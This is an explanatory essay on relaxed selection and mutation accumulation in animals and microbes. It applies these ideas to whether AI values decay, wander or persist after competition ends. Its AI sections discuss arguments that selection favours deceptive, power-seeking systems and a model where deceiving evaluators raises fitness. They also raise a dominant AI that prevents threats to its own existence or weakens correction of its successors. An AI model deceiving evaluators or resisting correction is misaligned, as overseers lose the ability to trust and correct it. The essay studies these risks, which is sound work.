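# Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation as a model for AI values after competition ends

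## Relaxed selection and the question about AI values

Relaxed selection is the weakening or removal of a source of selection that used to maintain a trait. In one well-studied case, California ground squirrels in the Lake Tahoe basin have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years, according to *Relaxed selection in the wild*, a 2009 review by Lahti, Johnson and colleagues. These squirrels still recognise rattlesnakes as dangerous and throw sand at them, but they have lost almost all their resistance to the venom, even though both defences stopped being useful when the snakes disappeared. In an Arctic species with some three million years of relaxed selection, both defences have gone.

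### Selection, mutation and drift

Members of a population differ, and they pass on some of these differences, called heritable variation, to their young. New variation comes from mutation, a change in the hereditary material. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and a random one that affects a working trait is more likely to damage it than to improve it. Johnson, Lahti and Blumstein (2012), in *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress*, compare this with buildings, which are easier to knock down than to put up. They note that the four limbs of land vertebrates probably evolved only once, while lineages have lost limbs dozens of times, perhaps 25 times among lizards and snakes alone.

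Fitness is the number of descendants an individual with a given trait can expect to leave, compared with others in the same environment. Selection occurs when heritable differences are correlated with differences in fitness, so that some variants become more common and others rarer. For example, a squirrel that resists venom survives more bites and leaves more young, most of which also resist venom.

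Selection also maintains a trait after it has spread, and this matters more for understanding relaxed selection. In every generation, mutation produces a few squirrels with weaker resistance. Snakes kill these squirrels at a higher rate, so the population's resistance stays roughly the same. Biologists call selection stabilising when it removes departures from one particular trait value.

Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of variants, caused by chance in who leaves descendants. If one of ten animals carries a variant that doesn't affect fitness, and each of the ten animals in the next generation inherits from a parent drawn at random, the chance that the variant disappears in that generation is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. With ten thousand animals and a thousand carriers, the next generation usually has between 940 and 1,060 carriers. Drift is therefore stronger in smaller populations,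 and in a small enough population it can even spread a harmful variant to every member.

### A neglected subject

Darwin knew that useless organs are extremely common in nature. He expected selection for economy to shrink them, but warned that an organ might have another function that would keep it in place after it lost its main one. His contemporary George Romanes thought that unused traits decay either because selection acts directly against them or because it no longer acts on them at all, a condition he called "panmixia" or "cessation of selection".

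The loss of disused traits received little study for a long time. In the twentieth century biologists settled on two explanations for it. These were mutation accumulation, the build-up of heritable changes that selection no longer removes, and antagonistic pleiotropy, in which one genetic change helps in one respect or environment and harms in another. But the founders of the modern synthesis, who joined Darwin's theory to genetics, wrote little about what they called "degenerative" or "regressive" evolution. Lahti and colleagues attribute this partly to a habit of seeing evolution as progress and partly to the difficulty of finding out why a trait disappeared. They write that as late as the 1990s, biologists generally assumed that a trait without a function is neutral and decays gradually.

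### What can happen to a trait

Selection can relax for several reasons. A population may become so small that chance outweighs fitness differences. A gene may duplicate, so that one copy performs the original function and selection no longer removes harmful mutations from the other. Lahti and colleagues focus on a third reason, a change in the environment, such as the disappearance of a predator.

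Their framework treats selection on a trait as a sum. Several agents usually act on it at once, each pushing in some direction with some strength. For venom resistance the total is

$$s_{\text{total}} = s_{\text{snakes}} + s_{\text{rest}}$$

and when the snakes go, $s_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains. It may be positive, zero or negative. This is why the removal of an old source of selection is harder to reason about than the arrival of a new one. A strong new source often tells a biologist which way the trait will move. When a strong old source disappears, Lahti and colleagues write, "no clear prediction emerges".

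Fitness can be pictured as a hill, with the trait's usual value at the top. Relaxed selection can flatten the hill completely, so that every value does equally well. It can also flatten only one side. Where there are no predators, an animal that has lost its escape behaviour suffers nothing, but one that flees more often wastes energy. The hill can become lower and broader without moving, as may happen when muddy water makes it harder for female fish to judge the males' displays. The top can also shift. Some plants make seeds without fertilisation but still need pollen to form the seed's food store, so the best amount of pollen for them is smaller than before but not zero. Lahti and colleagues think mixtures of these are common.

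From there a trait can take any of eight paths, and the review gives a probable example of each from nature:

- Another source of selection maintains the trait. Some bushcrickets reproduce asexually and have no mates to listen for, but they can still hear, perhaps because hearing helps them avoid bats.
- The trait takes on a new use, like the wings of flightless steamer-ducks, which now serve as paddles.
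- The trait persists with no apparent function. This is the most puzzling outcome and the hardest to establish, because a function that nobody has noticed would look the same.
- The trait weakens during the individual's development while its genetic basis survives. Moose that grow up without predators are less vigilant, but mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become watchful again.
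- Development switches the trait off altogether, as in the wingless castes of ants.
- On two further paths the genes change and the trait shrinks to a remnant, sometimes with changes in development playing a part.
- The trait disappears completely.

These paths overlap, and a trait can move from one to another. A trait that persists for a long time may still be disappearing.

Lahti and colleagues also drew two general conclusions that went against the older assumption of slow, neutral decay. First, most studies that specifically looked for selection against the disused trait found it. The trait used energy or did some harm specific to the new environment, and it no longer had a benefit to offset this. The eyes of cavefish are the usual example. Second, loss can be fast, because a few mutations are sometimes enough. In some wild fruit flies, two to seven changed letters in the DNA that regulates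 a single gene account for the loss of a wing spot.

The first conclusion calls for some caution because researchers tend to look for a cost where they already suspect one. The review's table of about twenty recent studies also includes only traits that shrank or vanished, so it cannot show how often traits persist. And Lahti and colleagues concede that biologists had not measured costs, or in many cases even the time elapsed, well enough to test predictions about how quickly traits decay in the wild.

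### Suspending competition among AI systems

People sometimes relax selection on purpose, as when doctors cut back on an antibiotic in the hope that bacteria will lose their resistance to it. Relaxation can also be an unwanted side effect, as when endangered animals bred in captivity lose their defences against predators and die in greater numbers after release. Lahti and colleagues list both as applications. The process is the same in each, but only in the second do people want to keep the trait.

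Proposals to stop AI systems from competing raise the same issue. An AI system's values are the dispositions that settle what it pursues or refuses across situations, judged by its behaviour. Some authors fear that competition will select for bad values, because the systems that spread most may not have the best ones. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich describe this as a worry about drives typical of evolved creatures, namely self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. They doubt that AI development resembles natural selection closely enough to produce such drives. But in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry grants that Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and that it works in silicon as well as in carbon. In *Reply to Boudry*, the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels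 and Szathmáry (2026) note that he agrees with them on the main danger, the uncontrolled evolution of AI systems. The two sides disagree about how near that danger is.

An older version of the fear does not depend on aggression. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined a population of uploads, human minds running as software, that stay competitive by handing over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, until perhaps nothing conscious is left. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work, because nothing else is rewarded. In both, agents that spend part of their effort on humour, love or play fall behind. Bostrom's remedy was to change the incentives, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds we value. He argued that a single state could not do this alone, because its rivals would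 outperform it and selection would reappear between states.

A post-competition world is a situation in which AI systems no longer gain or lose copies, resources or influence by outdoing one another. It could come about in more than one way:

- One system becomes dominant. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be one, and so could a world government.
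- The competitors reach an agreement that holds. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton too, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another.
- Somebody restricts copying. In the abstract that The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces, Müller and colleagues propose to "gate replication", to treat variants of a model as genetic material, and to reshape selection so that it disfavours deception and loss of control.

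None of these would necessarily end selection. Bostrom's singleton would continue selection but control it, and might run evolutionary algorithms to increase diversity. If copying were limited, systems could still compete for users or money unless something else prevented it.

Suppose, though, that competition does stop. The values AI systems have at that point are like the squirrels' defences after the snakes had gone. Three things could then happen to them along a lineage, meaning a system together with its copies, updated versions and successors. They might decay, moving steadily away from what earlier members pursued, slowly if errors accumulate or quickly if holding the value is a disadvantage. They might wander, changing in no preferred direction, so that nobody could predict where they would end up. Or they might stay the same. The first two are usually called value drift, provided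 that the earlier members did not aim at the change.

Whether it would be better for AI values to persist or decay depends on what competition has left behind. If it has already produced deceptive or greedy systems, persistence is the bad outcome and decay might be welcome. If the values are good, the aim is to keep them, and Bostrom pointed out in 2004 that this would not happen automatically. The original agents would have to survive with unchanged preferences or pass them on to their successors nearly intact. If even a few agents occasionally switched to other values, at least as many would have to switch back.

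### Competition and human choice

Two kinds of selection currently act on AI systems, and either could stop without the other. The systems compete, and those that outdo their rivals gain users, copies and money. Developers also choose which systems to keep by testing models, retraining or discarding them, and releasing the versions they prefer.

Boudry's Human Progress article *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as human control over reproduction. Dogs are mostly safe because breeders do not breed from those that attack people. Animals that escape this control are feral. Müller and colleagues draw a similar line for AI, between "breeder" settings that humans control and open "ecosystem" settings. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but think it will be hard to use in governance until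 someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

Combining the two sources gives four situations:

| | People choose which systems to keep | People no longer choose |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems compete** | Developers select, under pressure from rivals | Whatever helps a system to spread becomes commoner |
| **Systems do not compete** | Developers select, without that pressure | Neither source maintains any value |

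If developers' testing maintains a system's disposition to refuse harmful requests, and competition weakens it because a more compliant rival attracts more users, then the disposition should be more secure after competition ends, as long as the testing continues. If the testing stops, the disposition loses that support whether or not competition continues. Competition could instead help maintain honesty, if users leave a system that misleads them for one that does not. Ending competition would then relax selection for honesty, even if developers go on choosing systems as carefully as before.

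It may be difficult in practice to end competition while people keep selecting among AI systems, because they need several systems to choose from and competitors supply most of them. Bostrom makes a related point about states. A badly run country may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to them or copy what works there, but a bad singleton would face none of these corrections. If the singleton is itself an AI system, people may also have lost the power to replace it, since a singleton is by definition able to prevent threats to its own existence. Competition and selection by people would then end together. If developers instead agreed to stop competing but kept testing and replacing their models, only the competition would end.

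## How a trait changes when selection stops: bias, random change and correction

A trait can go on changing after selection on it has stopped, because offspring may differ from their parents in a systematic way. In 1970 George Price, an American working on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that separates this kind of change from the change that selection causes:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

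It compares a generation of parents with their offspring. The symbols mean the following:

- $z$ is one parent's value for the trait, such as its resistance to venom, and $\bar z$ is the average over all the parents.
- $\Delta\bar z$ is the average among the offspring minus the average among the parents.
- $w$ is a parent's fitness, here the number of offspring it actually leaves, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$.
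- $\Delta z$, without the bar, is the difference between the average of a parent's own offspring and that parent.
- $\operatorname{E}$ means the average over all the parents.
- $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$ is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of $w$ times $z$ minus the product of their two averages. It is positive if parents with a high $z$ tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

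The part with the covariance is the selection term. The other part is the transmission term, which *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* calls "change due to transmission biases". A transmission bias is a systematic difference between parent and offspring that arises from copying or learning rather than selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation in two steps, which explain why $w$ appears in both terms. The first step counts each parent in proportion to the offspring it leaves, and the second lets offspring differ from their parents, so the bias of a parent with three offspring counts three times.

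### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A hundred ground squirrels live among snakes, and for simplicity each young squirrel has one parent.

| Parents | Resistance ($z$) | Young per parent ($w$) | Difference between young and parent ($\Delta z$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 60 | 4 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 6 | 3 | −0.5 |

Resistant squirrels leave more young, but mutation makes the young a little less resistant than their parents. This drop is largest when the parents are most resistant.

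The parents' average resistance is 4, and they leave two young each on average. The average of $w$ times $z$ is 8.8, so the covariance is $8.8 - 2 \times 4 = 0.8$, and the selection term is $0.8/2 = +0.4$. For the transmission term, the average of $w$ times $\Delta z$ is −0.8, and dividing by 2 gives −0.4. The two terms cancel, so average resistance stays at 4, and somebody who measured only the average would detect neither effect.

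If the snakes are removed, every squirrel leaves three young whatever its resistance. Fitness no longer varies, so the covariance is zero and the selection term disappears. The transmission term is now the plain average of the losses, −0.36, and average resistance falls to 3.64 in one generation. The transmission loss is slightly smaller than before because the most resistant parents, whose young lose most, no longer leave more young than the others. The same mutations arose while the snakes were present, but selection offset their effect on average resistance.

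### What the equation leaves open

Price's equation is true of any parents and offspring, which limits what anyone can learn from it. *Price's equation made clear* describes it as a mathematical identity that follows from rearranging definitions, not a prediction. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield criticised the equation as a mere tautology, while Steven Frank, who has built much of his work on it, considers its generality a strength. Both have a point about relaxed selection. The equation shows that a trait can keep changing after selection stops, but finding out how much it will change requires measuring or modelling the transmission term.

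Other sources of selection, such as developers' choices, may keep the selection term from going to zero, and a trait that has become a burden will have a negative covariance with fitness. Even without selection, the term is zero only on average, because $w$ counts actual offspring, including those left by luck, and the resulting chance fluctuations are genetic drift.

Because the equation contains no genes, it also covers things that people or machines learn from one another. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language and states that it holds for genetics, learning and culture, even when copying is inaccurate. The relative sizes of its terms can be quite different outside genetics, though. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives a hypothetical example in which songs become simpler with each generation of singers,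 by more than chance can explain. A biologist who saw a comparable trend in animals would suspect selection, since nothing else in genetics is likely to produce steady change towards what looks like good design. This inference fails for songs because each singer may simplify a song slightly while learning it, and then every song becomes simpler even if all of them have equally many imitators.

AI systems learn much of what they pass on, so they may resemble the songs more than the squirrels. A steady trend in their values would not show that competition was causing the trend, and ending competition might not stop it.

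### A model of one lineage

A simple model can stand in for the missing information. Let $z$ now be the departure of a lineage's value from its starting point, so that $z = 0$ at the beginning. In each generation

$$z_{\text{next}} = (1-k)\,z + b + \text{noise}$$

Here $b$ is the transmission bias, the average shift per generation. The noise is a random shift with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The correction strength $k$ is the fraction of the existing departure from the original value that correction removes in each generation. If $k = 0$, it removes nothing, and if $k = 1$, each generation starts from the original value.

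This illustration reduces a system's values to one number, and the figures below are not measurements, although biologists have measured the corresponding quantities for some organisms in the laboratory. With $b = -0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the random shift in a typical generation is several times larger than the bias.

Without correction, the biases add up. After 100 generations the average departure is $100 \times (-0.01) = -1.0$. The random shifts partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of generations, to $0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$. If many lineages started from the same value, about 95% of them would have departures between −2 and 0.

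With $k = 0.1$ the outcome is very different. The average settles where the correction exactly offsets the bias, at $b/k = -0.1$, because a tenth of 0.1 is 0.01. The spread settles at

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-(1-k)^2}} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.19}} \approx 0.115$$

The average covers nine tenths of the way to its final value in about 22 generations and then levels off. It never returns to its starting point because a constant bias always keeps it some distance away. Halving $k$ doubles that distance.

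The possible fates of a value are different settings of the same three numbers:

| Outcome | $b$ | $\sigma$ | $k$ | Average after 100 generations | Spread after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Slower decay, with weak correction | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.63 | 0.33 |
| Wandering | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Staying put through correction | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.115 |
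| Staying put through exact copying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A value can therefore stay the same either because something keeps correcting changes to it or because nothing disturbs it. The two cases look much alike from outside until correction stops and the value that depended on it starts to change.

Decay and wandering are also hard to tell apart early on. The effect of bias grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the effect of noise grows with the square root of that number, so noise dominates at first. With these figures the two are equal after 25 generations, at 0.25 each. Following a single lineage for ten or twenty generations would therefore be unlikely to reveal the bias, even though the bias determines where the lineage goes in the long run.

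The model's least realistic feature is probably that it treats $b$, $\sigma$ and $k$ as constants. If a system can influence how people test and correct its successors, a change in its values could weaken the correction. The departure would then grow, weaken the correction further, and never settle.

### Where correction comes from in nature

Biologists commonly use an equation of this form for a trait under stabilising selection. Its continuous-time version is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards a fixed value. For such a trait, the correction comes from selection, as when snakes killed the less resistant squirrels.

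The strength of this pull depends on the shape of the fitness hill. Harris gives a standard model in which the hill is a bell curve of width $s$ and mutation shifts each offspring by a random amount with typical size $m$, in no preferred direction. He uses it to explain "survival of the flattest", in which a population on a low, broad hill can do better than one on a tall, narrow hill, because fewer of its mutants fall off the side. Experiments with viruses have borne this out. The same assumptions also fix the correction strength. With $\nu = m^2/s^2$, they give

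$$k = 1 - \frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}$$

For a hill much wider than a typical mutation, this is roughly $m/s$. If the hill is ten times as wide as a typical mutation, $k$ is about 0.095, close to the value in the worked example. If selection then relaxes and the hill becomes ten times wider, $k$ falls to about 0.01 once the population's variation has adjusted. On flat ground, $k$ is zero. In this model, relaxing selection means lowering $k$, which can start a stable trait moving even if $b$ and $\sigma$ stay the same.

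Selection can correct a trait only when there are variants to choose among. In a lineage with one member at a time, selection can't do this, however harsh the environment, because no better variant exists to replace a member that fails. Any correction has to act on the member itself, for example by testing and retraining it.

### What AI systems inherit

Squirrels inherit mostly DNA, and a generation is the time from birth to breeding. An AI system passes on its dispositions through several channels at once, each with its own kind of generation.

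| What passes on | One generation | How a change can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | A new version trained from the old one | Training for one purpose alters other behaviour |
| Prompts, the standing instructions given to a system | One revision of the instructions | A person or the system rewords them |
| Memory, the notes a system keeps between sessions | One update of the notes | A summary leaves something out or distorts it |
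| Training data written by earlier models | A new model trained on that text | Developers filter the text, or the new model learns it imperfectly |

Generations can pass much faster in a system's memory than in its weights. A hundred generations take fifty years if a developer trains a new version every six months, but about four days if a system rewrites its notes every hour. So a bias of −0.01 per generation could be negligible in the weights and serious in the memory.

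It is less clear what corresponds to mutation in AI. Errors in copying files are too rare to matter much, so the changes that count come mainly from training, editing and redesign. Boudry and Friederich, who dispute Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, complain that he never makes clear whether variation in AI would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers, and whether the changes would be small or large. They expect large, designed leaps to be common. They also point out that developers borrow from one another, so lines of descent mix in a way that is unusual among animals. Two lineages that learn from the same text may pick up the same bias, and comparing them will then not reveal it.

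Harris takes the idea of designed change furthest. In his model, each AI program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each successor receives, which is its fitness. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, but a program might design a descendant that has little in common with it, and the lineage practically never returns to an earlier design. Harris therefore replaces the fitness landscape with an endlessly branching tree. In his simplest example, the tree has only one branch, so every program has exactly one possible successor. Selection has no effect there, and fitness may even decline towards zero, because the designs alone determine the path. If people gave every program the same computing power, his model would behave in much the same way on a tree with many branches, because the outcome would depend on what the programs tended to design.

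For such a lineage, the bias $b$ probably matters more than the noise, because designers change things for reasons. But the model with $b$, $\sigma$ and $k$ assumes many modest steps, and one radical redesign could outweigh a hundred of them.

A million running copies of one checkpoint, a saved state of a model's weights, are not a population of a million in the evolutionary sense. All the copies have the same weights, so there is no variation in the weights for fitness to covary with, and deleting half of the copies leaves the inherited material unchanged. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution for a similar reason, because some viruses spread more than others but they have no source of mutations.

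Suppose the developer then trains one successor and replaces all million copies with it, so that they all change by the same amount. After 100 uncorrected generations with the figures above, every copy has the same departure, which could easily be anything between −2 and 0. A million lineages that had changed independently would also be scattered over that range, but their average would almost certainly be within about 0.001 of −1.0. Having many copies protects against random change only if the copies vary and their differences get into later versions. Separate memories could produce such differences, but only if successors inherit the memories or train on them.

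### Natural selection or breeding

How much AI values would change when competition stops depends on how competition has shaped them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will probably shape AI systems and make them selfish. As Boudry and Friederich present it, his argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in reproduction, and heredity. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy and build on the successful ones. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and he expects these agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

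Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows, since dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced many meek and obedient animals. They argue that selfishness follows only if selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for theory, but Boudry and Friederich consider it decisive for predicting what AI systems will be like.

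Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition erodes safety. Airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its designers understand it less well. They reply that farmers bred plants and animals for centuries without knowing what a gene was, but admit that such breeding could go wrong and that potatoes, for example, often turned out poisonous.

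In the reply mentioned in the previous section, Müller and colleagues objected that many people besides the developers select AI systems. A platform may prefer whatever holds users' attention, and an attacker may prefer whatever evades a filter. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that this is still breeding, with many breeders, as was normal for crops and dogs before modern breeding programmes. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one character. He grants that some breeders will want harmful traits, but attributes the harm to their intentions, not to evolution.

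The disagreement is partly about words, but it is also about whether the people doing the choosing can see the trait they care about. Breeders can easily identify a dog that bites. In Harris's model people control reproduction as completely as breeders do, but if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Replying to a related worry, Boudry and Friederich argue that a system that hides its selfishness must have been selfish already, and that deceptiveness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This objection is strong if deception evolves gradually from harmless beginnings, but weaker if, as Harris assumes, small deceptions increase fitness from the start and evaluators miss them. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined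 tasks instead of by human judgement.

The two views differ on what is lost when competition stops. If Hendrycks is right, the main loss is a pressure towards selfishness. In Price's terms, the covariance between selfishness and fitness falls to zero. Systems that were already selfish would stay selfish unless transmission bias or correction changed them, so it matters how long competition has run before it stops. Hendrycks also argues that competition favours effectiveness, so systems could become less capable without it.

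If Boudry and Friederich are right, AI systems are docile because companies, regulators and customers have been choosing docile ones. Boudry says laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, and he cites Will Rinehart's argument that pressure to release new models has pushed companies to build better alignment tools. Ending competition would then weaken correction by customers and leave the rest to regulators and the company's own testers.

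Boudry and Friederich expect that even if people stopped choosing altogether, very capable AI systems would plan their own development, keeping some features and discarding others, rather than leave it to chance. That would be a new source of correction, possibly a strong one, but it would pull the lineage towards whatever values the systems had when they took over the choosing.

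## Decay through accumulated mutations

Proteins show why random mutation tends to damage a working trait. A protein is a chain of amino acids that works only when it folds into a particular shape. A chain of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single substitutions, since each position could hold any of 19 others. Many of these substitutions loosen the fold a little, and some destroy it. Only a few would improve the protein, because selection has had a long time to spread improvements.

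Mutation therefore produces a transmission bias towards decay in a trait that selection has refined. We cannot infer the rate of decay from this reasoning. To measure it, biologists have to let mutations build up without selection, which normally removes most harmful mutations before anyone can count them.

### Mutation-accumulation experiments

The standard method, which *Experimental Evolution in Tetrahymena* describes, is to keep populations as small as possible for many generations. Genetic drift is then so strong that harmful mutations spread about as easily as harmless ones, apart from the very worst. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, describe the first experiment of this kind to use replicate lines of a mammal, the house mouse. It took about seven years and went as follows:

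1. They began with a brother and sister from a strain whose breeders had mated siblings for several hundred generations. The two were almost genetically identical, so nearly all the differences that appeared among their descendants had to be new.
2. They bred the pair's descendants for three generations and froze some embryos to preserve the ancestral state.
3. They divided the other descendants into 55 separate lines.
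4. In every generation they set up about three brother–sister matings per line, then picked one litter at random and took the next parents from it at random. A mother with many young therefore had no advantage over a mother with few.
5. When the lines had reached generation 16, they thawed the embryos and bred 20 control lines from them. They put the control mice on bedding from the other lines, so that all the animals would carry the same microbes, and compared mice born during the same months.

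Over 21 generations, litter size in the experimental lines rose by 13.5%, but it was 3.6% below that of control mice bred from the frozen ancestor and living at the same time. Something in the environment had probably increased litter size in all the mice and hidden a small genetic loss. Tails became 5.0% shorter over the experiment but were only 1.1% shorter than the controls' tails, so most of that change was environmental too.

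If the loss in litter size built up over 16 generations, it amounts to about 0.22% per generation. The 95% confidence interval includes zero and extends to a loss of about 0.7%. Dumont (2024) concluded in a commentary on the experiment, *Little impact of new mutations on mammalian trait variation*, that new mutations had only weak effects on some traits.

Even this design doesn't remove selection completely. Four of the 55 lines had disappeared by generation 18, and if harmful mutations killed them, the surviving lines understate the damage. *The mutation landscape of Daphnia obtusa reveals evolutionary forces shaping genome stability* reports more direct evidence from water fleas. Eight lines that had accumulated mutations for an average of 482 generations, over more than twenty years, contained far fewer protein-changing mutations than chance would produce, so selection must have been removing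 some of them.

### Many small mutations or a few large ones

The same fall in average fitness can come from many slightly harmful mutations or a few very harmful ones. The Bateman–Mukai method, which A. J. Bateman and Terumi Mukai used on fruit flies, distinguishes the two cases by also measuring how much the lines diverge.

Suppose that each line acquires $U$ harmful mutations per generation on average, and that each mutation lowers fitness by the same amount $a$. Average fitness then falls in each generation by

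$$\Delta M = U a$$

Some lines happen to acquire more mutations than others. If mutations occur independently, the variance of their number equals the average number, $U$. Each mutation changes fitness by $a$, so the variance in fitness among the lines grows in each generation by

$$\Delta V = U a^2$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives the two estimates:

$$a = \frac{\Delta V}{\Delta M} \qquad\qquad U = \frac{(\Delta M)^2}{\Delta V}$$

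If average fitness falls by 1% per generation and the variance grows by 0.001, then $a = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1$ and $U = 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1$. Each line acquires on average one harmful mutation every ten generations, and each mutation reduces fitness by 10%. If the variance grew by only 0.0001, the same 1% decline would mean one mutation per generation, each reducing fitness by 1%.

Real mutations vary in their effects, and this biases both estimates. Suppose a line acquires 0.5 mutations per generation that each lower fitness by 1% and 0.05 that each lower it by 10%. Average fitness still falls by 1% per generation, and the variance grows by 0.00055. The method then gives 0.18 mutations per generation with an average effect of 0.055, although the true figures are 0.55 and 0.018. The estimate of $U$ should therefore be treated as a minimum and the estimate of $a$ as a maximum.

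In the previous section's model of one lineage, $\Delta M$ corresponds to the size of the bias $b$ and $\Delta V$ to the square of the noise, $\sigma^2$. The invented figures there, a bias of −0.01 and noise of 0.05, would describe a lineage that acquires a mutation with an effect of 0.25 about once in 25 generations.

### How fast fitness declines

Estimates differ widely between organisms, and some of the difference comes from the methods.

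| Organism | Fitness lost per generation | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies, early experiments | at least 1% | The control chromosomes may have changed too |
| Nematode worms | about 0.1% | The loss almost vanished in populations of ten |
| Mice | about 0.2% | The confidence interval includes zero |
| *E. coli* with faulty DNA repair | about 0.015% | The bacteria pass through some 23 generations a day |

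The first three figures come from Chebib and colleagues. In the fly experiments, researchers shielded chromosomes from selection by always pairing them with a special partner chromosome. Critics doubted whether the control chromosomes had stayed the same. A later fly experiment with three large control populations found a significantly slower decline than Mukai had. Other evidence suggests that a fly acquires about one harmful mutation per generation, and that such a mutation reduces fitness by about 2% when inherited from only one parent.

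*Rates of Fitness Decline and Rebound Suggest Pervasive Epistasis* reanalyses an experiment on 50 lines of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, in which researchers reduced each line to a single cell every day. The lines lost 10% of their fitness on average, and some lost 22%. The Bateman–Mukai estimates were 0.005 harmful mutations per generation, each reducing fitness by 3% on average. The bacterial figure is the product of these two estimates, a loss of 0.015% per generation, or about a third of a percent per day at 23 generations a day.

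Two other results support the view that mutations cause the decline. Kraemer, Böndel and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness change in relation to mutation number in spontaneous mutation accumulation lines*, sequenced the DNA of lines of a single-celled green alga and found that the lines with more mutations had lost more fitness. Damage to DNA repair also greatly speeds up the decline. In *Rapid Increase in frequency of gene copy-number variants during experimental evolution*, researchers suppressed a repair gene in worms, whose offspring fell from 464 to an average of 31 across only five lines in fifty generations. When the researchers restored the gene and let the populations grow, which allowed selection to act again, the worms' fitness increased.

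Fitness does not always decline, though. *Fitness Effects of Spontaneous Mutations in Picoeukaryotic Marine Green Algae* reports on four species of tiny marine algae over about 270 generations. In three of them, most lines showed no loss, possibly because their mutation rates are very low. Short experiments sometimes even produce lines fitter than their ancestor because a beneficial mutation happened to arise early, as *Warmer temperatures enhance beneficial mutation effects* notes.

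The speed of decay depends on an organism's genotype as well as on how many mutations it receives, because some genotypes tolerate mutations better than others. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* compares two virus genotypes. Researchers restarted each of the 24 lines per genotype from a single infection spot at every transfer. After about 25 generations, both genotypes had lost fitness, but one had lost much less.

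The worm result in the table may matter most for relaxed selection in general. Populations of only ten worms lost almost no fitness, which suggests that a few very harmful mutations cause most of the damage and that even weak selection removes them. In the previous section's terms, a small correction strength can be enough when departures are large and conspicuous. Many small harmful changes would be much harder to remove.

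### Unused functions in Lenski's bacteria

Mutation-accumulation experiments relax selection on the whole organism at once, whereas in nature selection usually relaxes on one trait and continues on the rest. The longest experiment that resembles the natural case began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid in which glucose is the only usable food. The populations number in the millions and go through more than six generations a day. Selection for growing on glucose is strong, but selection for using other foods is weak or absent.

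In 2000 Vaughn Cooper and Lenski tested the bacteria's unused abilities after 20,000 generations by measuring how actively they respired on 95 different carbon sources. They found widespread losses. Many had occurred early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest to glucose, and several populations had lost the same functions. Random mutations would rarely produce such a pattern, so Cooper and Lenski attributed the losses to antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that help on glucose do harm elsewhere.

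They had a second reason to doubt that neutral mutations were destroying the unused functions. Some of the populations had become mutators, which have faulty DNA repair and a mutation rate about a hundred times the normal one. If neutral mutations were the cause, the mutators should have lost many more of these functions than the other populations. They had lost slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

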